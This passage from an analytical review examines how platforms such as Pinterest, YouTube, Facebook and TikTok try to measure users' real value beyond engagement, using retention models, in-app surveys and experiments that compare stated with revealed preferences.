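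Saving posts and exploring chains of related posts were among the best signs. More clicking went with less activity later when the researchers measured clicks per post shown and compared them with the user's own recent habits, although clicks had also looked like a good sign at first.

Wang and colleagues then trained Pinterest's rankers to predict how much a user would do after opening a post. The reward for a post is

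R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the value of the next action, r₂ of the one after that, and so on. Saves, downloads and screenshots count, and γ makes later actions count for less. With γ = 0.9, a save at the third step counts 0.81 times as much as one at the first. A separate penalty lowers the scores of posts that people are likely to open and abandon almost at once.

They tested these changes on 1.5% of home-feed traffic for three to four weeks. Rewarding downloads and screenshots raised weekly active users by 0.1% and "successful sessions" by 0.36%. The first version of the penalty counted any opening shorter than a second with no further action. It improved the overall figures, but longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging and returning less. Wang and colleagues cut the limit to half a second for those users and adjusted the penalty's weight. In a month-long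 test, the new version raised successful sessions by 0.16% and time spent by 0.35%, and people hid and reported fewer posts. Daily and weekly activity trended upward in both groups.

These tests are good evidence that early signals can raise retention a little, but they don't show that users got more value. Pinterest counts a session as successful even if the user only opens one post. Wang and colleagues also support their choice of rewards by showing that people return about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. But in Agarwal and colleagues' model, moreish content produces quick returns.

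*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes another Pinterest model, which predicts whether users will go back to posts they saved. The model raised the number of active users by 0.1%. Going back to a saved post seems more deliberate than opening the app again, although that too is a judgment about what the behaviour means.

### What a return visit can mean

Some experiments support the idea that people eventually return less to content that merely hooks them. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from industry. The experts agreed that a change's early and late effects are usually in the same direction, but that changes to content quality are one of the exceptions. Facebook removed some of its quality criteria, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more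 active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks but was higher than in a comparison group after three months.

Few tests last that long, so platforms usually have to predict retention. One common method requires the surrogacy assumption, which *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) defines as a change's entire long-term effect passing through the early outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues give reasons to doubt predictions learned from ordinary logs. For example, people with more free time are more active both now and later, so early activity can predict retention without causing it. Optimizing for a good predictor can also make it unreliable. If activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, sending everyone a notification every seven days will raise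 the first without necessarily raising the second.

Even a perfect measure of retention wouldn't show why people come back. Agarwal and colleagues' model handles some of the reasons better than a plain count of visits would. Suppose a user opens an app every day because her running club organises its meetings there, or because it is the only source of news about her town. These visits raise her base rate, μ, but don't affect the ranking of items.

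But if the club has a quarrel that she feels obliged to follow for a week, the model will count her returns as a sign that she values posts about it. It would be wrong in the same way if particular content slowly got her into the habit of returning. Conversely, a tutorial that helps her fix a tap may be very valuable and give her no reason to return.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction and that people may keep returning to a service that doesn't serve their goals. They cite earlier research that found a positive correlation between utility and retention, so return visits, averaged over many users, should at least be a better guide to utility than engagement is. This is a reasonable defence of using the method to compare two versions of a feed, but it is less convincing for personal recommendations, because a user who returns out of habit against her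 own goals would get a feed based on those visits. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a platform could increase its daily active users with content moreish enough to keep people coming back.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a similarly cautious study of Netflix, states that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. It makes no precise claims about welfare, however, because people can make the same choice for different reasons, which can have different implications for their welfare.

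### Who presses the button

A click on "See less often" has a clearer meaning than a return visit. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends treating user controls such as this one as the most robust evidence of long-term value where they exist, but notes that only a fraction of users typically adopt them.

In the Twitter example, 1,000 presses had to represent 50,000 worthless notifications. Suppose the people who press the button rarely like anything, and users in general like worthless notifications three times as often as they do. Then 350 of the likes went to worthless notifications instead of 117, and the value of a like drops from 0.94 to 0.83. This is the same kind of selection bias that affected the song ratings on LaunchCast, and its size can't be measured from the log.

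Milli and colleagues defend the anchor by arguing that people give such strong feedback only when they are confident of their opinion. This makes each press more reliable, but the users who press may still be atypical. A user can also value a post and still want fewer notifications. Milli and colleagues accept that a measure of value always needs further checking. They recommend studying why people behave as they do, watching whether more users complain or leave once a platform adopts the measure, and giving users more ways to express an opinion.

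The woman with the clips would probably get the same feed under either method. She enjoys each clip as it plays, so she doesn't ask to see less comedy, and she comes back the next night. The Twitter model would count her likes as strong evidence of value, and the return model could well do the same with her nightly visits, but neither would show whether she wants to break the habit.

Asking her would be a more direct check. Milli and colleagues propose testing their estimates against surveys about what users value, but neither they nor Agarwal and colleagues made such a comparison. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, introduces a survey measure of whether people intend to return to the platform for content similar to what they have just seen. This could help distinguish planned returns from impulsive ones. But someone may intend to come back tomorrow to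 follow the quarrel in her running club and still wish she didn't have to. A survey meant to check the value of return visits would therefore also need a question about whether she was glad she came.

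## Surveys inside deployed platforms

Platforms can ask users what they think of an item, but few users would tolerate a question after every video. Platforms therefore show a short survey to a small sample of users, train a model on the answers, and use it to predict what everyone else would have said about every other item. The ranking score then combines this prediction with predicted likes and viewing times.

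### From clicks to questions

In 2008, YouTube recommended much the same popular videos to everyone. It later relied on clicks, according to a 2021 history of the recommender by Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's head of engineering. In 2011, the company noticed that people often clicked on a video without really watching it. For example, a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might open one video after another of people discussing the match in their bedrooms. YouTube added watch time to the recommender in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%.

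Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people spend time on videos they don't value. Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos they rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts ratings for people who didn't answer, and engineers keep some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

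By late 2017, YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users, Arab News reported. In one version, users rated a video from the past week by choosing one of five answers, from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". Goodrow conceded that some people would report satisfaction with a video claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. YouTube later used human evaluators to identify misinformation and demoted it even if viewers liked it. It is unclear how much weight YouTube gave the surveys. Arab News said viewing time was still the company's chief goal, and Mozilla has argued that YouTube continues to put engagement ahead of people's well-being.

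Facebook started by showing people two posts and asking which they would rather see (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, 2015, *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories*). Hoaxes attracted many comments and shares but did badly in these comparisons, so Facebook began ranking viral posts lower when people voted against them. Facebook's *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (2016) warned publishers that they might lose traffic if people clicked on their posts more than they reported wanting to see them.

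In 2019 Facebook began asking users, "Is this post worth your time?" It first used the answers to rank links, and in August began using them to rank photos and videos too (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*).

Surveys can also help with the dispute over how many likes a reply is worth. Facebook (2021) says that when a user is more likely to like one post but more likely to share another, it weighs the two predictions according to which actions people describe in surveys as more meaningful. This bases the weights on what users say, although someone still has to choose the survey question.

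### Who answers

In January 2026, Meta described the User True Interest Survey (UTIS), a model for Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos. Its engineers had presented the work in a paper at RecSys 2025, a conference on recommender systems. Each day, Facebook picks a random share of viewing sessions and asks users one question about a video they have just seen, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

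Random sampling avoids one of the problems with the LaunchCast ratings, because users don't choose which videos the question is about. But they can still ignore it. Meta corrects for this by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond, which is inverse propensity weighting again. Suppose that Facebook shows 10,000 surveys, half of them to frequent users and half to occasional ones (the numbers are invented):

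| | Frequent users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Answers | 200 | 50 |
| Answers that report a good match | 120 | 15 |
| Weight of each answer | 25 | 100 |

Without weights, 135 of 250 answers report a good match, or 54%. With weights, the share is

(120 × 25 + 15 × 100) / 10,000 = 45%

This assumes that within each group, people who answer have the same opinions as people who don't. If people in both groups are twice as likely to answer when a video matches their interests, the true share is only about 30%, and neither the answers nor the weights would reveal the error.

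Platforms can check the weights only against the data they record. In their survey about returning to the platform, Bakhshi and colleagues used age, region, activity and time on the platform to estimate each person's chance of answering. After weighting, the average differences between respondents and other users on these characteristics were below a tenth of a standard deviation, but the two groups may still have had different opinions of the videos.

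Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe a similar correction at TikTok in *USM*. They trained one model to predict survey answers and another to predict whether a user would answer at all. The number of surveys a user had answered before was among the second model's most important inputs. Weighting helped the first model with the quarter of users least likely to answer. Given one video that users had disliked and one they hadn't, it identified the disliked one 86% of the time, up from 71%. The test could include only users who had answered a survey, so it doesn't show whether weighting helps with people who never answer.

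Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people answer at random, which matters most when complaints are rare. Suppose that 1% of viewers find a video inappropriate, and that 5% of respondents pick "yes" or "no" at random. About 2.5% of respondents would then complain at random and just under 1% would complain sincerely, so almost three quarters of the complaints would be random.

### From answers to a ranking

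Facebook collects thousands of survey answers a day, far too few to learn each user's tastes from scratch. But its main ranking model already predicts how each user will behave towards each video. UTIS is a small extra layer that takes these predictions, along with some facts about the user and the video, and learns how they relate to survey answers. Meta first reduces the five-point answers to two categories, which loses detail but also removes some noise.

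A much simplified version might be

log-odds of a good match = −1 + P(finish) + 6 × P(like) − 10 × P(not interested)

where each P is a prediction from the main model. Suppose that the woman who watches clips in bed gets these predictions:

| | Finish | Like | Not interested | Predicted chance of a good match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 40% |
| Documentary | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 60% |

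The documentary scores higher, although she is much less likely to finish it. Because the survey layer is trained on users' answers, it treats finishing a video as weaker evidence of interest than liking it. But most of its information about her in particular still comes from predictions of her behaviour. If the main model underestimates her interest in the deep sea because she has rarely seen anything about it, the survey layer probably will too.

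Meta then gives videos with high predictions a modest boost in the ranking and demotes those with low ones. It also uses the predictions earlier, when choosing candidates. Bakhshi and colleagues published the exact rule for their own survey model. If p is the predicted chance of a positive answer, then

final score = base score + α, if p > 0.76

final score = base score − β(0.38 − p), if p < 0.38

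and the score is otherwise unchanged. They chose the upper cut-off so that 80% of the positive predictions above it would be correct, and the lower one so that 60% of the negative predictions below it would be. A platform that applied these cut-offs to the woman's 40% and 60% would leave both videos where they were. TikTok has no such neutral zone. It multiplies each predicted survey answer by a weight and adds the results to the rest of the score.

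### What changed on Reels

Meta compared UTIS with the rule it had previously used to infer interests:

| Measure | Earlier rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of predicted matches that were real matches) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches that it predicted) | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy (share of all predictions that were correct) | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Taken together, the figures in either column imply that about 39% of the videos were real matches. A rule that always predicted "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rule, which makes the earlier rule a weak baseline. Out of 1,000 videos with 393 real matches, the earlier rule would have picked about 369, about 178 of them correctly. UTIS would have done substantially better, picking 411, 260 of them correctly.

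Some press reports overstate the improvement. Social Media Today wrote that alignment with users' interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%, but that compares the old precision with the new accuracy. Precision rose by about 15 percentage points.

Meta also tested the model live on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. The company also reports better retention but gives no figure. All of these results are self-reported and lack margins of error.

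The better ratings show that the predictions still work when they determine what people see, which wasn't guaranteed. They are weaker evidence that people are better off, because Meta judged the model partly by answers to the same question it used to train it. The rise in engagement doesn't settle this either, since videos that are harder to stop watching could also cause it. The rise is also surprisingly large compared with the 0.17% increase in like rate in Bakhshi and colleagues' 14-day test of their own survey model, although a single type of response may not be comparable with Meta's total.

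### What the question measures

A video can match someone's interests without satisfying her, or satisfy her without matching her interests. A music fan may be bored by an interview with her favourite singer and still truthfully report a close match. Someone with no interest in plumbing may be satisfied with a tutorial that helps her fix a tap. Meta nevertheless describes the output of UTIS as the probability that a user is satisfied with a video.

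These surveys are even further from measuring reflective preference. If the question appears at 12:40, the woman can honestly answer that a comedy clip matches her interests "a great deal". Her answer would help the platform choose the next clip, but the question gives her no way to say that she would rather be asleep.

Bakhshi and colleagues compared Meta's question about interests with two others, one on whether the video was worth the user's time and one on how likely the user was to return for more posts like it. Each question received between 59,000 and 76,000 answers from 18 countries. Answers about returning correlated at 0.58 with answers about interests and at 0.63 with answers about whether the video was worth the time. They were more closely related to answers about time for videos on learning and DIY, and to answers about interests for videos on celebrities and fashion. A platform's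 choice of question may therefore affect which subjects its feed favours.

The question about returning improved predictions of whether people came back the next day, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%. It isn't surprising that people who say they will return are more likely to do so. The other two questions made no significant difference. Meta's claim of better retention on Reels could still be true, because answers that don't predict who returns might still help the platform choose better videos.

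Small changes in wording matter too. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Several had found that users answered significantly differently when asked whether a post made them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. Many users also give everything four or five out of five. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, so it does little to separate good posts from very good ones. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

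This sensitivity lets a platform choose a question because of the answers it produces. Cunningham and colleagues say that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey is poor independent evidence that users wanted Facebook to demote misinformation, though Facebook may have been right to do so.

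People remember a video best right after watching it, but asking later gives them time to reconsider. Bakhshi and colleagues asked immediately after each video. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, considers it an advantage that Facebook's "worth your time" surveys mostly happen outside the immediate reaction to a post. Some platforms ask about a whole session at the start of the next one. This comes closer to capturing the woman's regret about staying up late, but it misses anyone who deleted the app out of regret.

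### Quality, engagement and retention

Platforms have good commercial reasons not to replace engagement with surveys. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform longer than showing posts chronologically. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. On Twitter, users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The ranked feeds used for comparison also relied on other signals, so these figures don't isolate the effect of engagement predictions.

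Many participants had found that the most engaging items were often of low quality, meaning that they did poorly on a score that doesn't depend on the viewer, such as a rating for informativeness or spam. An internal Facebook analysis found that posts with very high reach were more likely than average to be ones users called "bad for the world".

Such comparisons can mislead if they cover only items people saw. Suppose quality and engagement are unrelated, but a feed shows only items that score highly on at least one of them. Most of the low-engagement items it shows will then be high-quality, so quality and engagement will appear to conflict. The participants knew about this problem and still believed the conflict was real, particularly for politics and health.

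Giving quality more weight usually reduces engagement somewhat at first. When Facebook tested removing quality criteria, impressions were up by about 0.4% after a month, well before activity fell. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, when the version with more clickbait would have looked better.

Five of the seven platforms were already using predicted survey answers. One reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and the actual answers. Part of the mismatch must come from answers that would change if the platform asked again. Even a weak prediction is useful for choosing among many items, though it is a poor guide to how one person feels about one video. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 10% of items with the highest predictions would get answers about 0.35 standard deviations above average.

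The evidence that surveys improve retention is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues state in their review's abstract that surveys can do so, but they are more guarded in the text. They report that several platforms had at least one survey model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention, but that other models on those platforms had shown no such link, and they knew of no clear public evidence. Bakhshi and colleagues have since reported a tiny gain in a live test lasting only 14 days, in which sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points.

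Surveys about people's overall experience come closer to what they want on reflection, but they are even harder to use. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a ranking change usually shifts such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months.

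A test needs about 6,000 answers in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 reliably, and 25 times as many to detect one of 0.01. A large platform could collect that many for an occasional major change, but not for every adjustment to a ranking score. It can get a usable answer about a single video much more easily, so it has a practical reason to keep asking about videos even when users complain about their whole evening on the platform.

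## Experiments that compare what people choose with what they say they want

A platform's surveys and logs rarely record the same person facing the same choice twice, but researchers can set up such comparisons. They can ask people to pick a film for tonight and another for next week, hurry one group and give another time to think, or pay people to stay off their phones and observe what they do after the payments end. Each experiment needs a proxy for reflective preference, and the results depend heavily on which one the researchers choose.

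### Films for tonight and films for later

*Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) studied choices between vices, which give a small reward now but cause large harm later, and virtues, which require a small sacrifice now but bring a benefit later. In one test, a laboratory experiment with lowbrow and highbrow films, people picked lowbrow films more often for immediate viewing than for a later date, according to *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009). Economists use the term present bias for this tendency to give too much weight to the present.

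People may also choose differently in advance for reasons unrelated to self-control. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) describes how people who choose several things at once for later pick more variety than people who choose each one just before consuming it. Someone who would pick a comedy on each of three evenings might pick two comedies and a documentary if she had to choose all three on Monday. She may have overestimated how soon she would tire of comedy. Which evening she picks the documentary for helps to distinguish this explanation from a self-control problem, because a taste for variety alone gives her no reason to leave it until last.

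Milkman and colleagues looked for present bias in an observational study of rental records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept a ranked queue of films and could hold three discs at a time for as long as they liked. When they returned one, Quickflix sent the next available film in their queue. The queue therefore recorded what customers planned to watch, and the order of their returns gave a rough idea of what they watched first. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006.

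The researchers scored the films using ratings from 145 American volunteers, who judged how much each film was a "should" (valuable in the long term) and a "want" (enjoyable in the short term). A film's score was its should rating minus its want rating. The volunteers rated 500 of Quickflix's films, and a statistical model estimated scores for the rest from facts such as genre and age. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, scored highest.

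Customers kept "should" films slightly longer, by about 2% for each standard deviation on the scale. The model predicts that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Milkman and colleagues also examined 11,964 pairs of films in which the customer had ranked one film above the other and received the higher-ranked film first. Customers returned the films in the opposite order 13.3% of the time when the first film had the higher "should" score, and 11.3% of the time when it had the lower one. The difference was 1.3 percentage points after adjusting for the customer and the films' lengths.

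These effects are small. If every pair had reversed at the lower rate, there would still have been about 1,350 reversals, compared with the 1,478 in the data. In an analysis of individual customers, 55% kept "should" films longer, when chance alone would give about half. The real effect on viewing order may be larger, because some customers must have watched the first film before the second arrived. But return dates can differ from viewing dates, and some discs may have gone back unwatched.

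A customer could also have a sensible reason to keep a highbrow film. She might like it enough to watch it twice, although popular films generally went back sooner. Or she might rarely want to watch a war documentary but value having one to hand when she does. Milkman and colleagues argue that experience would not change her behaviour in that case, but the delay was smaller among customers who had rented more films. With one standard deviation more experience, the effect of the score on holding time fell from about 2.1% to 1.3%. If these customers had been learning about their tastes rather than their self-control, they should have rented fewer highbrow films, but they didn't.

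The researchers also asked 121 people who had returned films out of order why they had done so. About 65% said the "want" film was more appealing when it was time to watch, and 31% said they were saving the "should" film for the right mood. The second answer could describe good planning or a poor forecast of one's own moods.

A streaming service with a watchlist has similar records of what each user planned to watch and what they watched. Morewedge and colleagues suggest moving algorithms from "wants" towards "shoulds" by observing behaviour over a longer period and comparing new users with experienced ones to uncover habits. The Quickflix data fit that advice, since experienced customers kept closer to their plans. But if a feed gradually makes people use it more, experienced users could be a worse guide than new ones to what people really want.

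### Recommenders trained on actual and ideal preferences

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built and compared recommenders for actual and ideal preferences. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers then trained models to predict both ratings for 10 of the articles from people's responses to the other 42.

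In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to the 42 posts. Each then received one recommendation, which chance determined would be the article the model thought she actually most wanted to read, the one it thought she ideally most wanted to read, or a random one. Both personalised versions beat the random one on every measure. For many people the two models picked the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 participants for whom they differed:

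| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
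| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All the ratings use a seven-point scale. People given the "ideal" article enjoyed it less, but they felt better off for having read it and were slightly more inclined to use the service again. Khambatta and colleagues registered 11 predictions in advance, and 10 came true. The exception was that people given the "actual" article were no more likely to say they would read similar ones in future.

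Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. This avoids selection bias in the ratings. It also makes the situation less realistic, although the pattern was similar for people who had chosen the article and those who hadn't.

The experiment is a weaker test of clicks against ideals than its title suggests, because both models learned from answers to questions rather than from clicks. A person who is asked how much she actually wants to read about a paternity scandal may still understate her interest. Even the choice to read an article was unusual, since the alternative was a random article from the set of ten and participants could not scroll past or leave.

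The two recommenders also differed in how well they hit their targets. Khambatta and colleagues checked this on the people in the training study for whom the models would have picked different articles:

| Participants' own rating (0–100) | Article picked by the "actual" model | Article picked by the "ideal" model |
|---|---|---|
| How much they actually wanted to read it | 56.5 | 52.1 |
| How much they would ideally want to read it | 50.3 | 65.1 |

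Switching to the "ideal" model gave people about 4 points less of what they actually wanted and about 15 points more of what they ideally wanted. This trade-off looks good partly because the "actual" model was not very good at recommending what people actually wanted. Khambatta and colleagues expect that a large company's data would produce more accurate recommendations and larger effects. If so, the loss of clicks and enjoyment could grow along with the benefits.

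The researchers picked the ten articles partly because they produced large differences between actual and ideal preferences. For example, the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the "actual" model the paternity scandal. The choice of model would make less difference in an ordinary feed, where the two preferences agree on many items. The study also covers only one article in one sitting, so it can't show whether people would return to a service that recommended articles they enjoyed less.

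### Fast choices and the algorithms trained on them

Researchers can use time pressure to compare impulsive and deliberate choices without asking people about their ideals. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, used this method to study bias against people from other groups. They expected quick choices to show more of this bias than slow ones, and algorithms trained on quick choices to reproduce it.

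Their model makes the chance that a user engages with a post

1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − bg)))

where u is the post's value to her, g is 1 if its author belongs to another group and 0 otherwise, and b is the bias, which is larger when she chooses fast. Take a post with u = 2. She engages with it 88% of the time if the author is from her own group. If the author is from another group, the figure is 86% with a slow-choice bias of 0.1 and 73% with a fast-choice bias of 0.5. (These values are invented.) The formula misbehaves for posts she dislikes. With u = −2, a bias of 0.5 raises the chance of engagement from 12% to 27%, so the model makes sense only for posts with positive value.

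In a laboratory experiment by Agan and colleagues, participants chose among films recommended by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested a particular group, and randomly chose which participants had to rush. Rushed participants favoured recommendations from their own group, while those with more time showed no detectable favouritism. The researchers then trained a recommender system on each set of choices, and the system trained on rushed choices ranked recommendations from other groups lower.

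An algorithm can also exaggerate the bias in its data. Suppose that posts by the user's own group have an average click rate one percentage point higher than posts by another group. Within each group, click rates vary with a standard deviation of 1 point for reasons the algorithm can observe, such as topic, and 5 points for reasons it can't. A random post from her own group then has a higher click rate than a random post from the other group about 56% of the time. But the algorithm's predictions leave out the variation it can't observe, so they favour the own-group post 76% of the time. Because a ranking depends on order, a small average bias can push many posts down the feed.

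Agan and colleagues then audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India, News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. Participants reported scrolling through posts more automatically than through suggested friends, so News Feed should show more bias. Participants also rated how much they wanted to see each post. News Feed ranked wanted posts higher, but in the American audit it ranked posts by friends of another race lower than equally wanted posts by friends of the same race. Same-race friends' posts in the bottom quarter for stated interest ranked nearly as high as other-race friends' posts in the next quarter up.

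The Indian audit found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims. Neither audit found detectable bias in People You May Know. The laboratory result is better evidence that speed is the cause, because the two Facebook algorithms differ in many other ways. The audits show that a similar bias exists on a real platform. In 2025 Agan and colleagues registered further online experiments on the idea.

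### Paying people to use their phones less

People can spend more time on an app than they would like because of habit, a self-control problem or both. If the app is habit-forming, using it today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. A person with a self-control problem uses the app more today than she would have chosen for herself yesterday. Reading the news every morning can be a habit without being a self-control problem.

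Allcott and colleagues designed *Digital Addiction* to separate the two. In spring 2020, about 2,000 American adults with Android phones installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other:

| Treatment | Reasoning | Change in daily use |
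|---|---|---|
| A payment of $2.50 for each hour of reduced use, for three weeks | If use stays lower after the payments end, past use was helping to drive present use | 56 minutes less (39%) during the payments, 19 less in the next three weeks and 12 less in the three after that |
| An option to set daily time limits on one's own apps, starting the next day | If people restrict themselves without payment, they expect to use the apps more than they now want to | 22 minutes less (16%) |

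The payments therefore showed habit, and the limits showed self-control problems. The finding that people are partly unaware of these problems is based on participants underestimating their future use, on average.

Converting these results into a share of use requires a model. The payments show how strongly use responds to money. If the response is proportional, a charge of about $1 an hour would have cut use by 22 minutes, as the limits did, so the limits removed temptation worth about $1 an hour. Habit then increases the effect. If a third of each reduction carries over into the next period, as the first weeks after the payments suggest, a lasting cut of 22 minutes would eventually grow to about 33. This calculation is rough, and the 22-minute average may already include some of the growth.

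Allcott and colleagues' full model also allows for self-control problems that people don't foresee and so don't set limits against. Under this model, people would use these apps an estimated 31% less if they had no self-control problems. That estimate depends on the model as well as the measurements. The participants were volunteers willing to install a tracking app, and the study took place early in the pandemic, when people had fewer other things to do.

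### Limits as evidence of what people want

A usage limit that someone sets on her own phone is a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts her later choices. Someone who always acts as she planned gains nothing from such a restriction and loses the freedom to change her mind. So a person who accepts one, especially if she pays for it, probably expects to want something later that she disapproves of now. Commitment devices are unusual evidence of reflective preference because choosing one is an action that shows what a person thinks of her other actions.

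Milkman and colleagues describe a test in which a bank in the Philippines, working with researchers, offered some former clients an account that committed them to save. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions had shown more present bias were more likely to accept. Their answers therefore predicted a real decision to restrict their use of their own money.

The evidence is harder to interpret when people turn a commitment down. A person may decline because she has no self-control problem, because she has one and doesn't know it, or because she expects to have good reasons to break the limit. If the woman who watches clips in bed sets a limit of midnight and then overrides it, she may have given in to temptation, or she may have had a bad day and sensibly decided that she needed another half-hour of comedy. A researcher who treats the limit as what she really wants and ignores the override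 has to assume that her judgment was better when she set the limit.

Limits are also better evidence of how long people want to watch than of what they want to see. With the woman's midnight limit, the feed could still show her clips until midnight. A recommender could learn more from narrower commitments, such as a cap on celebrity gossip, but users can only make the commitments that the app offers.

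### One minute of scrolling and ten coins

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared quick reactions with deliberate choices among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and respond instinctively. Half the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy sites and highly partisan pages. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal news feed.

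Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but they didn't engage with those sources significantly more. Kim and colleagues plot the two distributions but don't report the average gap. The study can't show how common such gaps are, because it deliberately excluded people who didn't have one. Of the 48 people who started the survey, 38 passed the other checks, and 34 of them showed a gap. Some of those 34 declined an interview or didn't turn up, and the researchers dropped one for poor data, which left 20.

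The figure of 34 out of 38 is based on a generous definition of a gap. A participant had one if she engaged with a low-quality post and gave that kind of content one coin or none. If she spread her ten coins as evenly as possible over the eight posts, six posts would get one coin each. Someone with no preference could therefore easily have counted as having a gap.

In the survey and in hour-long interviews, participants mostly blamed the algorithms. They thought platforms promote controversy because it gets reactions and brings in money, and that a few highly opinionated users distort what everyone sees. One recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then getting many more. These factors may explain what appears on real feeds, but they don't explain the behaviour in the experiment, because the mock feed showed a fixed set of posts and didn't adapt to anyone's responses. The timer and the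 instruction to be instinctive are likely reasons that participants responded to posts of a kind they had little wish to see.

Interview participants also arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for one of three imaginary users: a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random orderings did. Most participants talked about balance and accuracy, and only five mentioned entertainment. However, four of the 20 produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, taking the view of a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't choose accurate posts because they couldn't tell which sources to trust.

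### People who say what sounds good

Social desirability bias could also explain all these gaps. People may say they want serious journalism because it sounds better than wanting gossip. If this bias explains the whole gap, people's clicks show what they really want, rather than their stated ideals, and a platform that followed those ideals would give them a worse feed.

This objection applies to several parts of the study by Khambatta and colleagues. The word "ideally" encourages respectable answers, as do questions about whether an article made the reader better off. Both groups answered the same questions, so a general wish to please the researchers would raise both sets of scores without changing the difference between them. But if people feel obliged to speak well of finance tips and badly of a paternity scandal, random assignment doesn't help, because the groups read different articles.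 The willingness-to-pay answers are no more reliable, since nobody had to pay.

Kim and colleagues didn't label posts as low-quality when participants allocated coins, and they used imaginary users in the interviews so that participants wouldn't have to defend their own tastes. This makes it easier to be frank, but a participant may fill a stranger's feed with what she thinks is good for people, which may differ from what she wants to read herself. The coin allocations agreed better with these curated feeds than with the engagement ranking. However, participants made both the allocations and the feeds deliberately, knowing researchers would see them, so a desire to look good could have influenced both in the same way.

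Agan and colleagues address the objection in their Facebook audits. Participants didn't know that the study was about discrimination, and the researchers found no bias in People You May Know using the same kind of self-report. If people had exaggerated their interest in other groups, the exaggeration should have appeared there too. This argument is good but not decisive, because people may feel more pressure to claim interest in a friend's post than in a stranger's profile.

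The laboratory film choices may have the same problem, even though participants only had to pick a film. Those with more time had more opportunity to notice the names and consider how their choices might look. Slower choices may be closer to what people value or just more carefully chosen to make a good impression, and the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

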